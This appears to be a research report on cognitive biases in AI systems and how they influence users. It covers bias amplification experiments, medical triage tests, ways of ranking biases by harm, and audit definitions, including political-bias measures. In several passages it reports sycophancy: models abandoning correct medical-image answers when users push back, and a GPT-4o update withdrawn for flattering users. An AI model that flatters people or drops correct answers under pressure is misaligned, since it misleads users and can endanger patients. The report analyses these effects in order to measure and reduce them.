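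1. Fifty people judged the faces without help and answered "more sad" 53% of the time, a slight bias.
2. Glickman and Sharot trained an image classifier on those answers. It answered "more sad" for 65% of new sets.
3. Another 50 people judged sets of faces, saw the classifier's answer to each one, and could then change their own.

Before seeing any of the classifier's answers, people in the third step chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. This rose to 56.3% during the interaction and reached 61.4% in the last of six blocks. They were not simply copying the classifier, because these figures count only their first answer to each set, given before they saw the classifier's answer to that set.

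The classifier exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. Suppose the labels were random, except that 53% were "more sad". Nothing in the pictures would help to predict the label, so the best strategy would be to answer "more sad" every time. When Glickman and Sharot trained the classifier on labels like these, it did that. When they trained it on correct labels with 3% switched to "more sad", its bias stayed at 3%.

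People also learned more from the classifier because they knew it was an AI. When it disagreed with them, they changed their answer 33% of the time, but only 17% of the time when they were told its answers came from another person. Their bias still grew in that case, though less. Answers that participants knew came from other people, and really did, had no significant effect. When deciding whether to tell readers that a text is AI-generated, an experimenter should therefore match what readers would see in practice.

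Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, but they did not train another classifier on the third group's answers, and that group ended up slightly less biased than the classifier. The AI exaggerated a human bias and other people adopted much of it, but the experiment does not show that the bias would keep growing with each round.

In a second experiment, people estimated what percentage of a field of dots was moving to the right. One algorithm overestimated the answer by about 25 points on average, and working with it for 30 trials raised people's own estimates by about 2 points. In a follow-up experiment with five blocks of trials, people's bias averaged 5 points and grew over time. An accurate algorithm made people's own estimates more accurate. The two algorithms had equal influence, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more, so asking readers whether a text swayed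 them is not a reliable way to measure its effect.

Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a commonly used image generator. When they asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85% of the pictures showed white men. In the experiment, 100 participants looked at six faces of different races and sexes and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. Among those who then saw the generated pictures, the share of choices that went to white men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, it fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. These changes differ by about 7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1 to 13, so the effect could be very small. This is a social bias, but the same design would work for a cognitive one.

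None of these AI systems was a language model, and people in these tasks made hundreds of quick judgements with little other information to rely on. Someone who reads one AI summary a day would probably pick up its bias much more slowly, if at all.

### Warnings and good advice

Gao, Xia and Zhong (2025), in *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content*, studied how people choose among AI-generated images, as someone might when preparing an advertisement. They collected 1,110 images from ChatGPT, Midjourney and Canva and found that the tools reproduced and amplified stereotypes about sex and race. In five preregistered experiments with 2,994 US adults, people picked stereotyped images more often when more of the options were stereotyped. Making people aware of the stereotypes, an obvious remedy, changed their choices only when they saw the stereotype as harmful.

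Some of the effect of the options would occur even if people chose at random. If three of four images were stereotyped, they would pick a stereotyped one 75% of the time, and if only one were, 25% of the time. To measure a person's own preference, an experimenter has to compare their choices with these rates. Gao and colleagues attribute the choices to both the options and people's existing biases. For developers, changing the options looks more promising than adding a warning, because it also works on people who see no harm in the stereotype.

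AI advice can also reduce a reader's biases. The Behavioural Insights Team, a research consultancy, tested 3,793 British and American adults for *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). Some answered a series of questions on their own, and others had to consult an assistant based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each question was a paired test. In one, people had booked a hotel room for a meeting and then learned of a better room that was free. Half had already paid a nonrefundable $300 fee, and half had paid only $30.

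Without AI advice, the share of people who kept the hotel was 29 percentage points higher after the larger payment, a clear sunk-cost effect. With AI advice, the gap was 16 points, so the advice reduced the bias by 13 points. The difference between the two gaps is the right measure here because counting how many people chose the better room would mix a general improvement in choices with a reduction in the influence of past spending.

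The advice also reduced outcome bias. People were less likely to abandon the more reliable of two routes after one unlucky trip, and the gap between them and people who had no unlucky trip fell from 32 points to 10. In an anchoring test, people guessed how many babies are born in the US each day after seeing a random anchor of 100 or 50,000. The higher anchor raised the median guess by about 24,000 without AI and 2,000 with it.

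The same assistant made people more susceptible to the decoy effect. They chose between a cheap magazine subscription and an expensive one, and half of them also saw a decoy that cost as much as the expensive option but offered less. The decoy made the expensive option more popular only among people who used the assistant. When there was no decoy, the assistant sometimes warned that the high price was a trick and steered people to the cheap option. When there was one, it correctly identified the decoy but still recommended the expensive option because it was better than the decoy.

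These results may make the AI look more helpful than it was, because using it took longer. Of the people who started, 94% of the group without AI finished, compared with only 70% of the group that had to use it. If impatient people are more prone to these biases and also more likely to quit, the AI group would look less biased even if the advice had no effect. An experimenter can reduce this problem by giving the control group a task that takes equally long.

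### From the laboratory to ordinary use

Laboratory effects may shrink in ordinary use. A shopper can usually see the star rating, the price and other reviews as well as the summary. If a quarter of shoppers read only the summary, and the full 32-point effect applied only to them, the overall effect would be 8 points. BIT treats what people say they would do as a likely upper limit on what they actually do. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the effect on willingness to repair a relationship was about a third as large for people's own conflicts as for imagined ones, which also suggests that effects shrink as the situation becomes more real. But the two experiments differed in other ways, including the length of the exchange.

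Alessa told UC San Diego that the effect might be much more extreme in a high-stakes setting. A patient who reads a slanted summary of a medical report has more to lose than someone buying a headlamp, so the harm could be greater. But the patient also has more reason to ask questions and read the original, which might reduce the effect on the decision. The purchase experiment had only one level of stakes, so it can't show whether higher stakes make the effect larger or smaller.

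Repetition can strengthen an effect, as it did in Glickman and Sharot's experiments. BIT's participants had much briefer exposure, and when BIT removed the assistant and asked similar questions about gym classes and a cinema ticket, people who had used it were no less biased than the rest. Glickman and Sharot say further research is needed to find out how long the biases they induced last. Researchers could measure this by inviting participants back after a week, with half of them still using the AI in the meantime.

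Even a small effect on each reader matters when many people read the same summary. Shoppers who skim a long page of reviews will misread it in different ways, and many of their mistakes will cancel out. If they all read one summary instead, its slant pushes them all in the same direction. *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) cites a survey in which 58% of US adults said they refer to AI summaries when searching online. If 10,000 people read a misleading summary of a headlamp and the effect on purchases is only 3 percentage points, a tenth of the laboratory figure, the error still changes 300 purchases.

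The online shop could measure this directly by showing its summaries to a random half of its customers. If 5% of visitors normally buy, the rule of thumb above gives about 30,000 people per group to detect a change of half a percentage point, which is feasible for a large shop. The shop should also record how many buyers return the product. Higher sales with no more returns might mean that the summaries helped people find something they liked, while a higher return rate would suggest that the summaries misled them.

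## Ranking biases by the harm they do

An auditor who can test only a few biases should pick the ones that do the most harm. Bias scores are a poor guide to harm because they measure how much a model's answers change, but not how those changes affect the people who rely on the answers.

A test of OpenAI's consumer health tool shows how far apart the two can be. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave the tool 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. The versions varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles such as a lack of insurance, and whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms. The tool chose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department. In borderline cases, where physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels, the reassurance raised the share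 of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Ramaswamy and colleagues count this as anchoring and report an odds ratio of 11.7. (The percentages alone give about 4.5, so the published figure presumably comes from a model that adjusts for differences between cases.)

Yet 30 of the 32 changed recommendations stayed within the range the physicians considered acceptable, and reassurance had no significant effect in cases with a single right answer. The tool's most dangerous mistake was telling patients in an emergency to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which it did in 33 of 64 responses. All of these concerned two conditions, an asthma attack and a diabetic crisis. The tool made no such mistake in 128 responses about strokes and other textbook emergencies, so the 52% error rate does not apply to emergencies in general. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage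 failure* (2026) also objects that the tool had to answer with a single letter and could not ask questions. Even so, missing an emergency is the more serious error because it can kill, whereas most of the anchored answers would have done no harm.

We would expect this pattern because a small push changes a decision most easily when the options are almost equally good, which is also when the change does little harm. Suppose a patient gains 10 points if a treatment works and loses 10 if it fails. With a 55% chance of success, the treatment's expected value is 0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 10 = 1 point, so a patient who refuses it because of a badly worded summary loses 1 point on average. With a 95% chance of success, the same refusal loses the patient 9 points on average.

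### What a ranking needs

Ranking biases by harm requires estimates of how often each bias occurs, how much it changes people's decisions, what is at stake, how many people it reaches, and whether anyone would notice in time to correct the problem.

Test sets tend to exaggerate how often a bias occurs. For *OMIT the Action* (2026), Lee, Song and colleagues built a test of omission bias, a preference for doing nothing whatever the outcome. They selected moral dilemmas on which five simulated philosophers disagreed. Eight models showed the bias in about 30% of the selected dilemmas, but in only 12% of a sample of the rejected ones. The selection makes sense for comparing models, but ranking biases by harm requires the rate in ordinary requests. The rates that Knipper and colleagues reported are also shares of test items.

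The second estimate concerns people's decisions, which may move much less than the model's answers. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), by Cheng (not the Cheng who studied sycophancy), Chan and colleagues, describes an experiment with 162 people who reported medical training. Participants answered questions from the US medical licensing exam, read a model's analysis, and could then change their answers. Averaged over eight models, they changed 27.6% of their answers. Only 2.8% of answers went from right to wrong, and far more went from wrong to right, so accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%.

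Cheng, Chan and colleagues define the harm done by wording as

value lost = R* − R,

where R* is the expected payoff for someone who makes rational use of the model's information, and R is the payoff for the actual reader. This is a good definition because it ignores changes of mind that cost nothing. The 2.8% does not measure it, though, since some of those people followed a model that was wrong about the medicine. People abandoned a correct answer 10.3% of the time when the model's answer was wrong and 5.6% of the time when it was right. The second figure is closer to the effect of wording, but some of those people might have changed their minds on any second look.

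The stakes depend partly on whether the loss can be reversed. A patient can't undo an operation the way a shopper can return a tablet. *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* makes the related criticism that overall accuracy treats all errors alike, even though a misdiagnosis caused by anchoring and an overlooked rare disease have different consequences.

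A rare error can be important if many people use the system. When the description of borderline symptoms included a relative's reassurance, 2 of the 240 answers changed to an unacceptable level. If a million people a month described borderline symptoms this way, the same rate would give about 8,300 such answers a month.

Cognitive biases are especially hard for users to notice. Someone who asks a question once never sees the answer that a different wording would have produced, and either answer may look reasonable. Users can't rely on the model's stated confidence to spot the problem either. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of cases, including all 23 in which they underestimated an emergency.

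### Five ways of choosing the worst bias

Many researchers would put social bias first. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026) notes a broad consensus that developers should reduce stereotypes in models, because stereotypes hold back groups that have long faced discrimination. There is no such consensus about cognitive biases. Total losses don't capture the whole case for this ranking. If one bias costs 1,000 random customers $10 each and another costs 1,000 women $10 each, the totals are equal, but the second is also unfair, and the same women may face it again at the next shop.

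The ChatGPT Health test covered both anchoring and racial bias, and only anchoring had a significant effect. This does not show that racial bias does less harm, because the data are compatible with the tool underestimating urgency anywhere from 8 percentage points less often to 14 points more often for Black patients than for white patients.

Some biases belong under both headings. In *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), a patient with frontotemporal dementia says, in culturally framed language, that he does not see phantoms or spirits. Eight of 11 models diagnosed Lewy body dementia, which typically involves visual hallucinations. When the case used the clinical phrase "no hallucinations", eight of 11 chose Pick's disease, the right answer. This is a paired test of wording, but the bias would hurt people who describe illness in the terms of a particular culture.

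Others put confirmation bias first, along with sycophancy, because these stop people from correcting their other mistakes. The blogger Scott Alexander has called confirmation bias the one that is "destroying civilization" and most of the rest cute quirks. On this view, someone who misjudges a probability can learn better from evidence, but not if they look only for evidence that they were right. A sycophantic model makes this worse by supplying that evidence. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models*, a review, describes tests in which a user confidently disputed what a medical image showed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave up a correct answer in 46% of trials and GPT-4.1 in 59%. The review calls this the most underrated patient-safety result in its field, because tests of accuracy or equal treatment cannot detect it. But the user was wrong in every trial, and in practice the harm also depends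 on how often users insist on a wrong answer.

A third approach weights bias by the field in which people use the model. In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) gave bias a weight of 3 in medicine, law, recruitment and mental health, 2 in education, recommendations and translation, and 1 in news summaries and general chatbots. They reason that mistakes in the first group can do irreversible harm, while a reader of a slanted news summary can usually look elsewhere. These weights are a sensible default, but the risk also varies within each field. A medical assistant that suggests a time for a check-up is less dangerous than a general chatbot that tells someone with chest pain to wait. Mekky and colleagues accept that particular uses may need different weights.

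Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, drew on existing lists to select biases relevant to advanced AI. They looked for biases that could affect how people think about unprecedented catastrophes and dropped those with weak evidence or no convincing example. They included availability because nobody can remember a human extinction, so people may underestimate the risk of one. The list concerns the judgement of developers, policymakers and the public, so it is not evidence about what models write. It also relies almost entirely on the size of the stakes. How far availability shifts decisions about AI safety is unknown, and they propose experiments to find out.

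Dentella and colleagues doubt that cognitive biases should be listed as harms before someone shows that they lead to bad results in a particular setting. Many are useful shortcuts, as defenders of heuristics argue, and a bias that helps in one context can hurt in another. Removing a bias also requires choosing what should replace it. For example, a self-driving car that never swerves has an inaction bias, but any other policy also determines who gets hit. Dentella and colleagues describe two options, removing all biases or keeping those that work well in practice, and point out that the second requires deciding what counts as working well.

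These rankings disagree mostly because each relies on one or two criteria. Social bias ranks first when the criterion is who suffers, sycophancy when it is whether errors get corrected, and biases in medicine or advanced AI when it is how high the stakes are. Even with good evidence of how often each bias changes a decision, ranking them would still require a judgment about how much a concentrated harm matters compared with a widespread one.

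### Doing nothing in moral dilemmas

Omission bias seems likely to do harm. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four models with 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work. The models preferred inaction more strongly than the people did. A second study, with 474 people, reworded the dilemmas and found that most models, unlike the people, also tended to answer "no". A model's advice could therefore change depending on whether the question was about doing something or refraining from it. The models showed both biases again on everyday disputes from Reddit, in a comparison with 491 people.

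Cheung and colleagues also compared versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had both biases, but the version with only pretraining did not, and neither did one that other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. Training for chat may therefore cause these biases, whereas Itzhak and colleagues traced the biases they studied mainly to pretraining.

In Lee and colleagues' example of the paired design, you have hit a deer with your car, and it is suffering. In one version, a friend will put it down only if you say so. In the other, the friend will do it unless you object. Someone who favours euthanasia should answer "yes" to giving the instruction and "no" to stopping the friend. A model that answers "no" both times leaves the deer to suffer in one version and has it killed in the other. In medicine, a model with the same bias would let a scheduled operation go ahead but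 would not arrange it if it were unscheduled, even though the patient and the risks were the same.

Across the 218 selected dilemmas, the share in which a model showed omission bias by choosing inaction in both versions ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. But Gemini also chose to intervene in both versions 23% of the time, which left it consistent in only 71% of dilemmas. Llama 3.1 70B showed more omission bias, at 11%, but was consistent in 84% of dilemmas, so an auditor who looked only at omission bias would pick the less consistent model.

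In this test, inaction is also always the answer "no", so a model that merely preferred the word "no" would score 100% for omission bias. Cheung and colleagues found this preference, so the test should include questions where "yes" means doing nothing, such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?" The problem is serious, because Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, concluded from their work on option labels that earlier findings about models' moral judgements could not be upheld.

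These rates are hard to translate into a measure of harm. Lee and colleagues say that their score does not imply that action is better than inaction, and they chose dilemmas because moral theories disagree about them. A test for harm would use cases where doing nothing is clearly worse, such as failing to call an ambulance. The effect on users is also unknown. In *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), Maier said that the team had not examined whether people follow the biased advice.

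### Biasing details in medical cases

Medical tests are useful here because most questions have a correct answer. In *Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models* (2024), Schmidgall and colleagues added details to licensing-exam questions to try to trigger one of seven biases, and models' accuracy fell by 10% to 26%. Mekky and colleagues later ran the same test on newer models. The average change in accuracy was 1.9 percentage points for OpenAI's o4-mini, 4.3 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 14.4 for DeepSeek-V3. The danger depends heavily on the model, and a ranking based on the 2024 figures would overstate it for some later ones. Schmidgall and colleagues also warn that exam questions are a poor way to simulate bias in real medicine.

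*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) used a setup closer to a real consultation. A language model played a patient who either described the case neutrally or insisted on a wrong self-diagnosis while still mentioning the facts against it. After three rounds of conversation, the tested model chose one of four answers. The patient's insistence reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 82.3% to 73.8% and GPT-3.5's from 64.0% to 25.0%.

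Zuo and colleagues also report that more than a third of the errors matched the patient's belief, and take this as a sign of conformity. But each question had three wrong answers, so random errors would match a third of the time, and the patient always believed the most tempting one, which would make matches more likely even without conformity. The fall in accuracy is much better evidence, and it supports those who rank sycophancy and confirmation bias highly, although all six models were old by 2026 and real patients are seldom so stubborn.

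A patient's wording can change a model's advice even when the patient has no diagnosis in mind. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* examined advice about unruptured brain aneurysms, for which the best treatment is often uncertain. When patients sounded anxious, the models' recommendations mostly moved away from what a team of specialists had agreed on.

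Few studies grade how serious each error is. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) did so in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, which tested 17 models that had to request test results for patients with blood cancers. They found 93 errors in 1,008 pieces of reasoning and rated 27 as low severity, 56 as medium, 10 as high and none as critical, meaning able to harm a patient directly. Anchoring was the most common cognitive bias.

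The study's main evidence for anchoring is that 66% of diagnoses that were wrong or incomplete at the start remained so at the end, but this could also happen because some cases are hard. Giving a fresh model the same information without the earlier diagnosis would have isolated anchoring. Search satisficing, the medical term for stopping the search once an explanation seems good enough, may be more harmful. Models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, when the results that determine treatment arrived. Models that gathered more information were also more accurate (a correlation of 0.69), though this may be only because better models do both.

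None of these clinical studies followed real patients, so they measure errors that could cause harm and not the harm itself.

### Incidents and lists of harms

Incidents with released products provide some evidence of the harm biases do. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much, so sycophancy caused trouble outside the laboratory. To measure the damage, one would have to know what the same users would have done after talking to the previous version. For most biases, it is hard to tell whether the bias caused the incident at all. If a chatbot gives a customer a bad valuation after the customer mentions a number, an investigator has to rerun the conversation without the number to find out whether anchoring was responsible.

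General lists of AI harms don't make such incidents easy to find. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to collect about 575,000 Reddit posts about harm from AI and sort them into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. No category or subcategory is named after cognitive bias, and the word "bias" appears only under discrimination and unfairness. The model extracted "sycophancy and excessive agreement" as a concept from individual posts, but the concept did not get its own category.

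Rowe and colleagues compared their list with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which has 24 subdomains, and found that theirs fully covered 13, partly covered 8 and missed 3. The repository's broad domains include discrimination, misinformation and human-computer interaction. Sycophancy could go under the last, but anchoring fits badly under misinformation because an anchored estimate need not contain a false statement. AIAAIC, a public collection of incidents involving AI and algorithms, sorts harms largely by what people lose, such as money, health or autonomy. A loss caused by an anchored valuation fits easily there as a financial harm, but the entry would not show that anchoring caused it.

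The harm categories can cover the consequences of a cognitive bias, but not the bias that caused them. Adding "cognitive bias" as another type of harm would mix causes with consequences. It would be better to record the loss and the suspected bias in separate fields, and to note whether anyone has checked the link between them by rerunning the prompt.

Lists based on complaints also favour harms that people notice. In the Reddit data, 45% of posts fell under user frustration. A shopper who bought the wrong tablet because of a decoy would probably never know, and so would not post about it.

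### A worked ranking

Suppose the online shop has narrowed its list to four biases:

- Position preference: the assistant recommends the first tablet on the page.
- Decoy effect: a clearly worse tablet makes an expensive one look better.
- Anchoring: the assistant undervalues a used tablet because the customer mentioned a low number, and the customer sells it for too little.
- Sycophancy: the assistant agrees with a customer who has set their heart on an unsuitable tablet.

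The shop estimates the harm per month as

harm = customers exposed × share of answers shifted × share of decisions changed × share not put right × loss per decision.

All the values in the table are invented for illustration.

| Bias | Customers exposed | Answers shifted | Decisions changed | Not put right | Bad decisions left | Loss each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position preference | 100,000 | 20% | 30% | 90% | 5,400 | $10 |
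| Decoy effect | 40,000 | 25% | 30% | 80% | 2,400 | $20 |
| Anchoring | 2,000 | 60% | 75% | 80% | 720 | $50 |
| Sycophancy | 5,000 | 40% | 30% | 50% | 300 | $100 |

Anchoring shifts the largest share of answers, so it would probably rank first by bias score. By total loss it ranks third, costing customers $36,000, after position preference ($54,000) and the decoy effect ($48,000) and ahead of sycophancy ($30,000).

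This treats ten losses of $10 as equal to one loss of $100. The shop might disagree, because most customers can shrug off $10 but some can't afford to lose $100. Multiplying every loss by the same number would leave the order unchanged, so to give the stakes more weight, the shop has to raise the loss to a power:

weighted harm = bad decisions left × (loss / $10)ʷ.

With w = 1, this is the total loss in units of $10. With w = 2, a loss of $100 counts as much as a hundred losses of $10.

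| Bias | Weighted harm, w = 1 | Rank | Weighted harm, w = 2 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position preference | 5,400 | 1 | 5,400 | 4 |
| Decoy effect | 4,800 | 2 | 9,600 | 3 |
| Anchoring | 3,600 | 3 | 18,000 | 2 |
| Sycophancy | 3,000 | 4 | 30,000 | 1 |

The order reverses completely, although the facts about the assistant and its customers are the same. Position preference and sycophancy tie when w is about 1.26, so even a mild extra concern for large losses puts sycophancy ahead.

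### Reporting how firm the order is

An auditor who published only one of these rankings would be hiding a value judgement. The report should give the formula, every input and its source, and the ranking under at least two defensible weights. The shop can use paired tests to measure how often answers shift, and its own records to count how many customers return a tablet. But it may have to take the share of changed decisions from an experiment on other products, or guess it.

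When an input is uncertain, the most useful figure is the value at which the ranking changes. With w = 1, sycophancy moves from last place to first if it changes more than 54% of the affected customers' decisions instead of 30%. If the 30% is only a guess, the shop should test it experimentally before spending money on the other biases. The order of the top two is even easier to change, because the decoy effect overtakes position preference if the average loss from position preference is $8.80 instead of $10.

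The auditor can also report how likely one bias is to be worse than another. Suppose each of the four totals has a 95% chance of being within a factor of two of the true value, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. There is then a 59% chance that position preference does more harm than the decoy effect, and an 88% chance that it does more harm than sycophancy. The auditor could fairly report position preference and the decoy effect as tied.

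Harm weights do not always change a ranking much. Mekky and colleagues say that theirs substantially reorder eight models, with GPT-4.1 falling from second place to fourth. But their unweighted scores do not match the averages of the twelve dataset scores in their table. Claude 4's twelve scores average 60.9, not the reported 76.3, and GPT-4.1's average 48.6, not 60.3. With the correct averages, GPT-4.1 is fifth with or without the weights, and the only models that change places are neighbours less than 2 points apart. Mekky and colleagues published the score for each dataset, so users can redo the calculation with weights that suit their own application, as they advise.

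## Agreeing on definitions so that audits can be compared

Two audits for "framing" can measure different things. Malberg and colleagues used the word to mean that a model changes its choice when a prompt mentions 20% failure instead of 80% success. Alessa and colleagues used it to mean that a summary's sentiment differs from its source's. Their averages, 0.41 and 26.42%, are on different scales, so comparing them does not show which audit found more framing.

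A system could easily pass one audit and fail the other. Suppose a news site uses a model that rates a plan 5 out of 7 under either wording but turns a quarter of neutral articles into negative summaries. An auditor with paired prompts would find no framing effect, while an auditor who compared summaries with articles would find a serious fault. If the site's contract requires only "an audit for framing bias", the supplier can choose one its model will pass. This is easier when there are more audits to choose from. A system with a 50% chance of passing each of five independent audits has a 97% chance of passing at least one.

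### A written-out definition

A written attribute definition prevents this by specifying what the audit scores and how. It needs eight parts. The table explains each part and gives an example for a service that summarises news articles, using illustrative numbers.

| Part | What it settles | Framing in news summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Property | What the audit scores | Whether a summary gives a more or less favourable impression of the article's main subject than the article does |
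| Standard | What counts as unbiased | Faithfulness to the article, even if the article itself is slanted |
| Sample of uses | Which cases the result covers | A random 600 of the articles that the service summarised last month, each with the summary that users saw |
| Instrument | How the auditor gets an answer | Raters read both texts and say whether someone who read only the summary would think better of the subject, worse of it, or about the same |
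| Unit | What the number means | Percentage of summaries that change the impression, with "better" and "worse" reported separately |
| Threshold | Which results pass | The 95% interval for all changes ends below 10%, and the two directions differ by at most 2 percentage points |
| Judge | Who decides | Two trained raters with no ties to the developer, and a third who settles disagreements |
| Required agreement | When the labels are good enough to use | A kappa of at least 0.70 between the first two raters; otherwise the audit has no result |

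Suppose the raters decide that 30 of the 600 summaries make the subject look worse and 12 make it look better. In total, 7.0% of the summaries change the impression, with an interval from 5.0% to 9.0%, so the service meets the first condition. It fails the second, because the rates of worse and better impressions, 5.0% and 2.0%, differ by 3 points. This verdict is sensible, because if the service had no tendency in either direction, 42 changes would split this unevenly less than 1% of the time.

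Because the first condition applies to the end of the interval, the service can change the impression in at most 47 summaries out of 600, or 7.8%. In an audit of 100 articles, the limit would be 5, or 5%. A small audit is therefore harder to pass, which gives the developer a reason to pay for a large one.

The rule for settling disagreements between readers can greatly change an audit's result. In the earlier example of two readers and 100 passages, an auditor who counts only the passages that both readers labelled as misleading would report 10%, while one who counts every passage that either reader labelled as misleading would report 25%.

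For a human baseline, the auditor should also mix in some summaries by editors, without telling the raters which they are.

The 10% limit has no scientific basis. The right limit depends on how much harm a changed impression does, and an election service might want 3%. Writing the limit down at least lets people argue about it before they know who passes.

This definition doesn't cover omissions that leave the impression unchanged, or any effect on readers' choices. "Change of impression in news summaries" would be a better name than "framing bias", because a buyer would be less likely to assume it covers the 80% success problem.

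### What standards and laws supply

The best-known standards for bias in AI do not define any cognitive bias this way. Special Publication 1270 (2022), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts bias in AI into systemic, statistical and human bias. Its human biases include anchoring, availability and confirmation bias, and its glossary gives dictionary definitions of these terms. But it mainly covers errors by the people who build and use AI systems, and it has no test, unit or threshold for any of these biases.

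The technical report ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021) goes further for social bias by including formulas for comparing how a system treats different groups, such as whether it approves qualified applicants from each group equally often. These are measurable attributes, although a technical report sets no requirements. The report also describes human cognitive biases, including confirmation bias and automation bias, as sources of unwanted bias in a system, but it gives no comparable formulas for them.

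IEEE 7003 (2024) is a standard for the process of finding and reducing algorithmic bias. An organisation that follows it records its decisions in a "bias profile", which covers matters such as who might suffer from the system's errors and how well the data represent them. The organisation still has to choose its own measures and decide what level of bias is acceptable, so two companies could both follow the standard properly and publish figures that can't be compared.

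Under the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight, providers of high-risk systems must enable the people overseeing them to stay aware of automation bias, a possible tendency to rely too much on the system's output. This roughly defines an effect on the reader, but "too much" needs a standard, and the Act does not require any measure of it. One possible measure is the share of people who abandon a correct answer when the system is wrong, which was 10.3% in the experiment with medical licensing questions.

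New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in 2023, is far more precise. Employers who use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must get an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of the category / selection rate of the most selected category.

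If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the category that scores above the median.

Any two competent auditors working from the same records should get the same ratios, and an applicant can compare two employers. No published measure of cognitive bias has achieved that. The law doesn't require ratios for age or disability, however, and it sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. The ratio also depends on how selective the tool is. Selecting 2% of men and 1% of women gives 0.50, while selecting 99% and 98% gives 0.99, although the gap is one percentage point both times.

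The law's impact ratios also do not measure cognitive bias. Suppose a tool anchors on applicants' reference numbers and gives higher scores to people with higher numbers. If the numbers are unrelated to sex and race, every impact ratio will be close to 1, even though the tool is choosing people partly by an irrelevant number. A precise definition makes audit results comparable only for the property it defines.

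### Two measures of political bias

Political bias is the nearest precedent, although it is not a cognitive bias, because two large developers have published detailed methods for measuring it in free text. OpenAI published *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* in October 2025, and Anthropic published *Measuring political bias in Claude* that November.

| Part | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
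| Property | Five faults in a single reply: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving political opinions as the model's own, one-sided coverage, and unjustified refusal | Unequal help for opposing sides, with caveats and refusals scored separately |
| Standard | OpenAI's written rules on objectivity | Similar depth, engagement and evidence for both sides |
| Sample of uses | About 500 questions: 100 topics, each in five political slants | 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics |
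| Unit | Score from 0 to 1, lower is better | Percentage, higher is better |
| Threshold | None | None |
| Judge | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

OpenAI and Anthropic both worked mainly with US politics, and GPT-5 is the only model in both sets of results. OpenAI found about 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models than in their predecessors. Anthropic scored GPT-5 at 89% for even-handedness, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%), Grok 4 (96%), Claude Opus 4.1 (95%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%), and ahead of Llama 4 (66%). These findings are compatible, since OpenAI compared GPT-5 only with its own older models, but a buyer can't tell from them how biased GPT-5 is.

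The two definitions would rate some models differently. Anthropic's main measure would rate a model as even-handed if it told both left-wing and right-wing users that they were right, in equally long and well-supported replies. OpenAI's would penalise nearly every one of those replies for amplifying the user's view and for stating opinions. Another model might write three detailed paragraphs for one party's health policy and a few bullet points for the other's. Anthropic gives almost exactly this example of a pair that should score badly, but OpenAI's grader scores one reply at a time and might find nothing wrong with either.

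Audits also use different denominators. OpenAI estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so this figure is a poor guide to how often bias appears in the ones that do. If one reply in 100 were political, 0.01% of all replies would be 1% of the political ones. OpenAI also scores replies for bias, and even the reference answers that its staff wrote as models of objectivity did not score zero. Readers need the reference answers' score to judge how much of the 0.138 for OpenAI's older model o3 reflects bias.

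Graders can apply the same definition differently. Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of the same replies with the same instructions, and it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of pairs. Much of this agreement could be chance, because most pairs pass. If each grader passed 89.5% of pairs, the average score of the six models, they would agree on 81% by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.57. Human graders agreed only 85% of the time in a similar exercise, which would be a kappa of 0.20 on the same assumption. Anthropic points out that the models were more consistent than the people, but two models can agree because they make the same mistakes, and low agreement between people may also mean that the instructions do not define "even-handed" precisely enough.

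The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Adding one sentence to the definition of engagement could settle whether such a reply counts.

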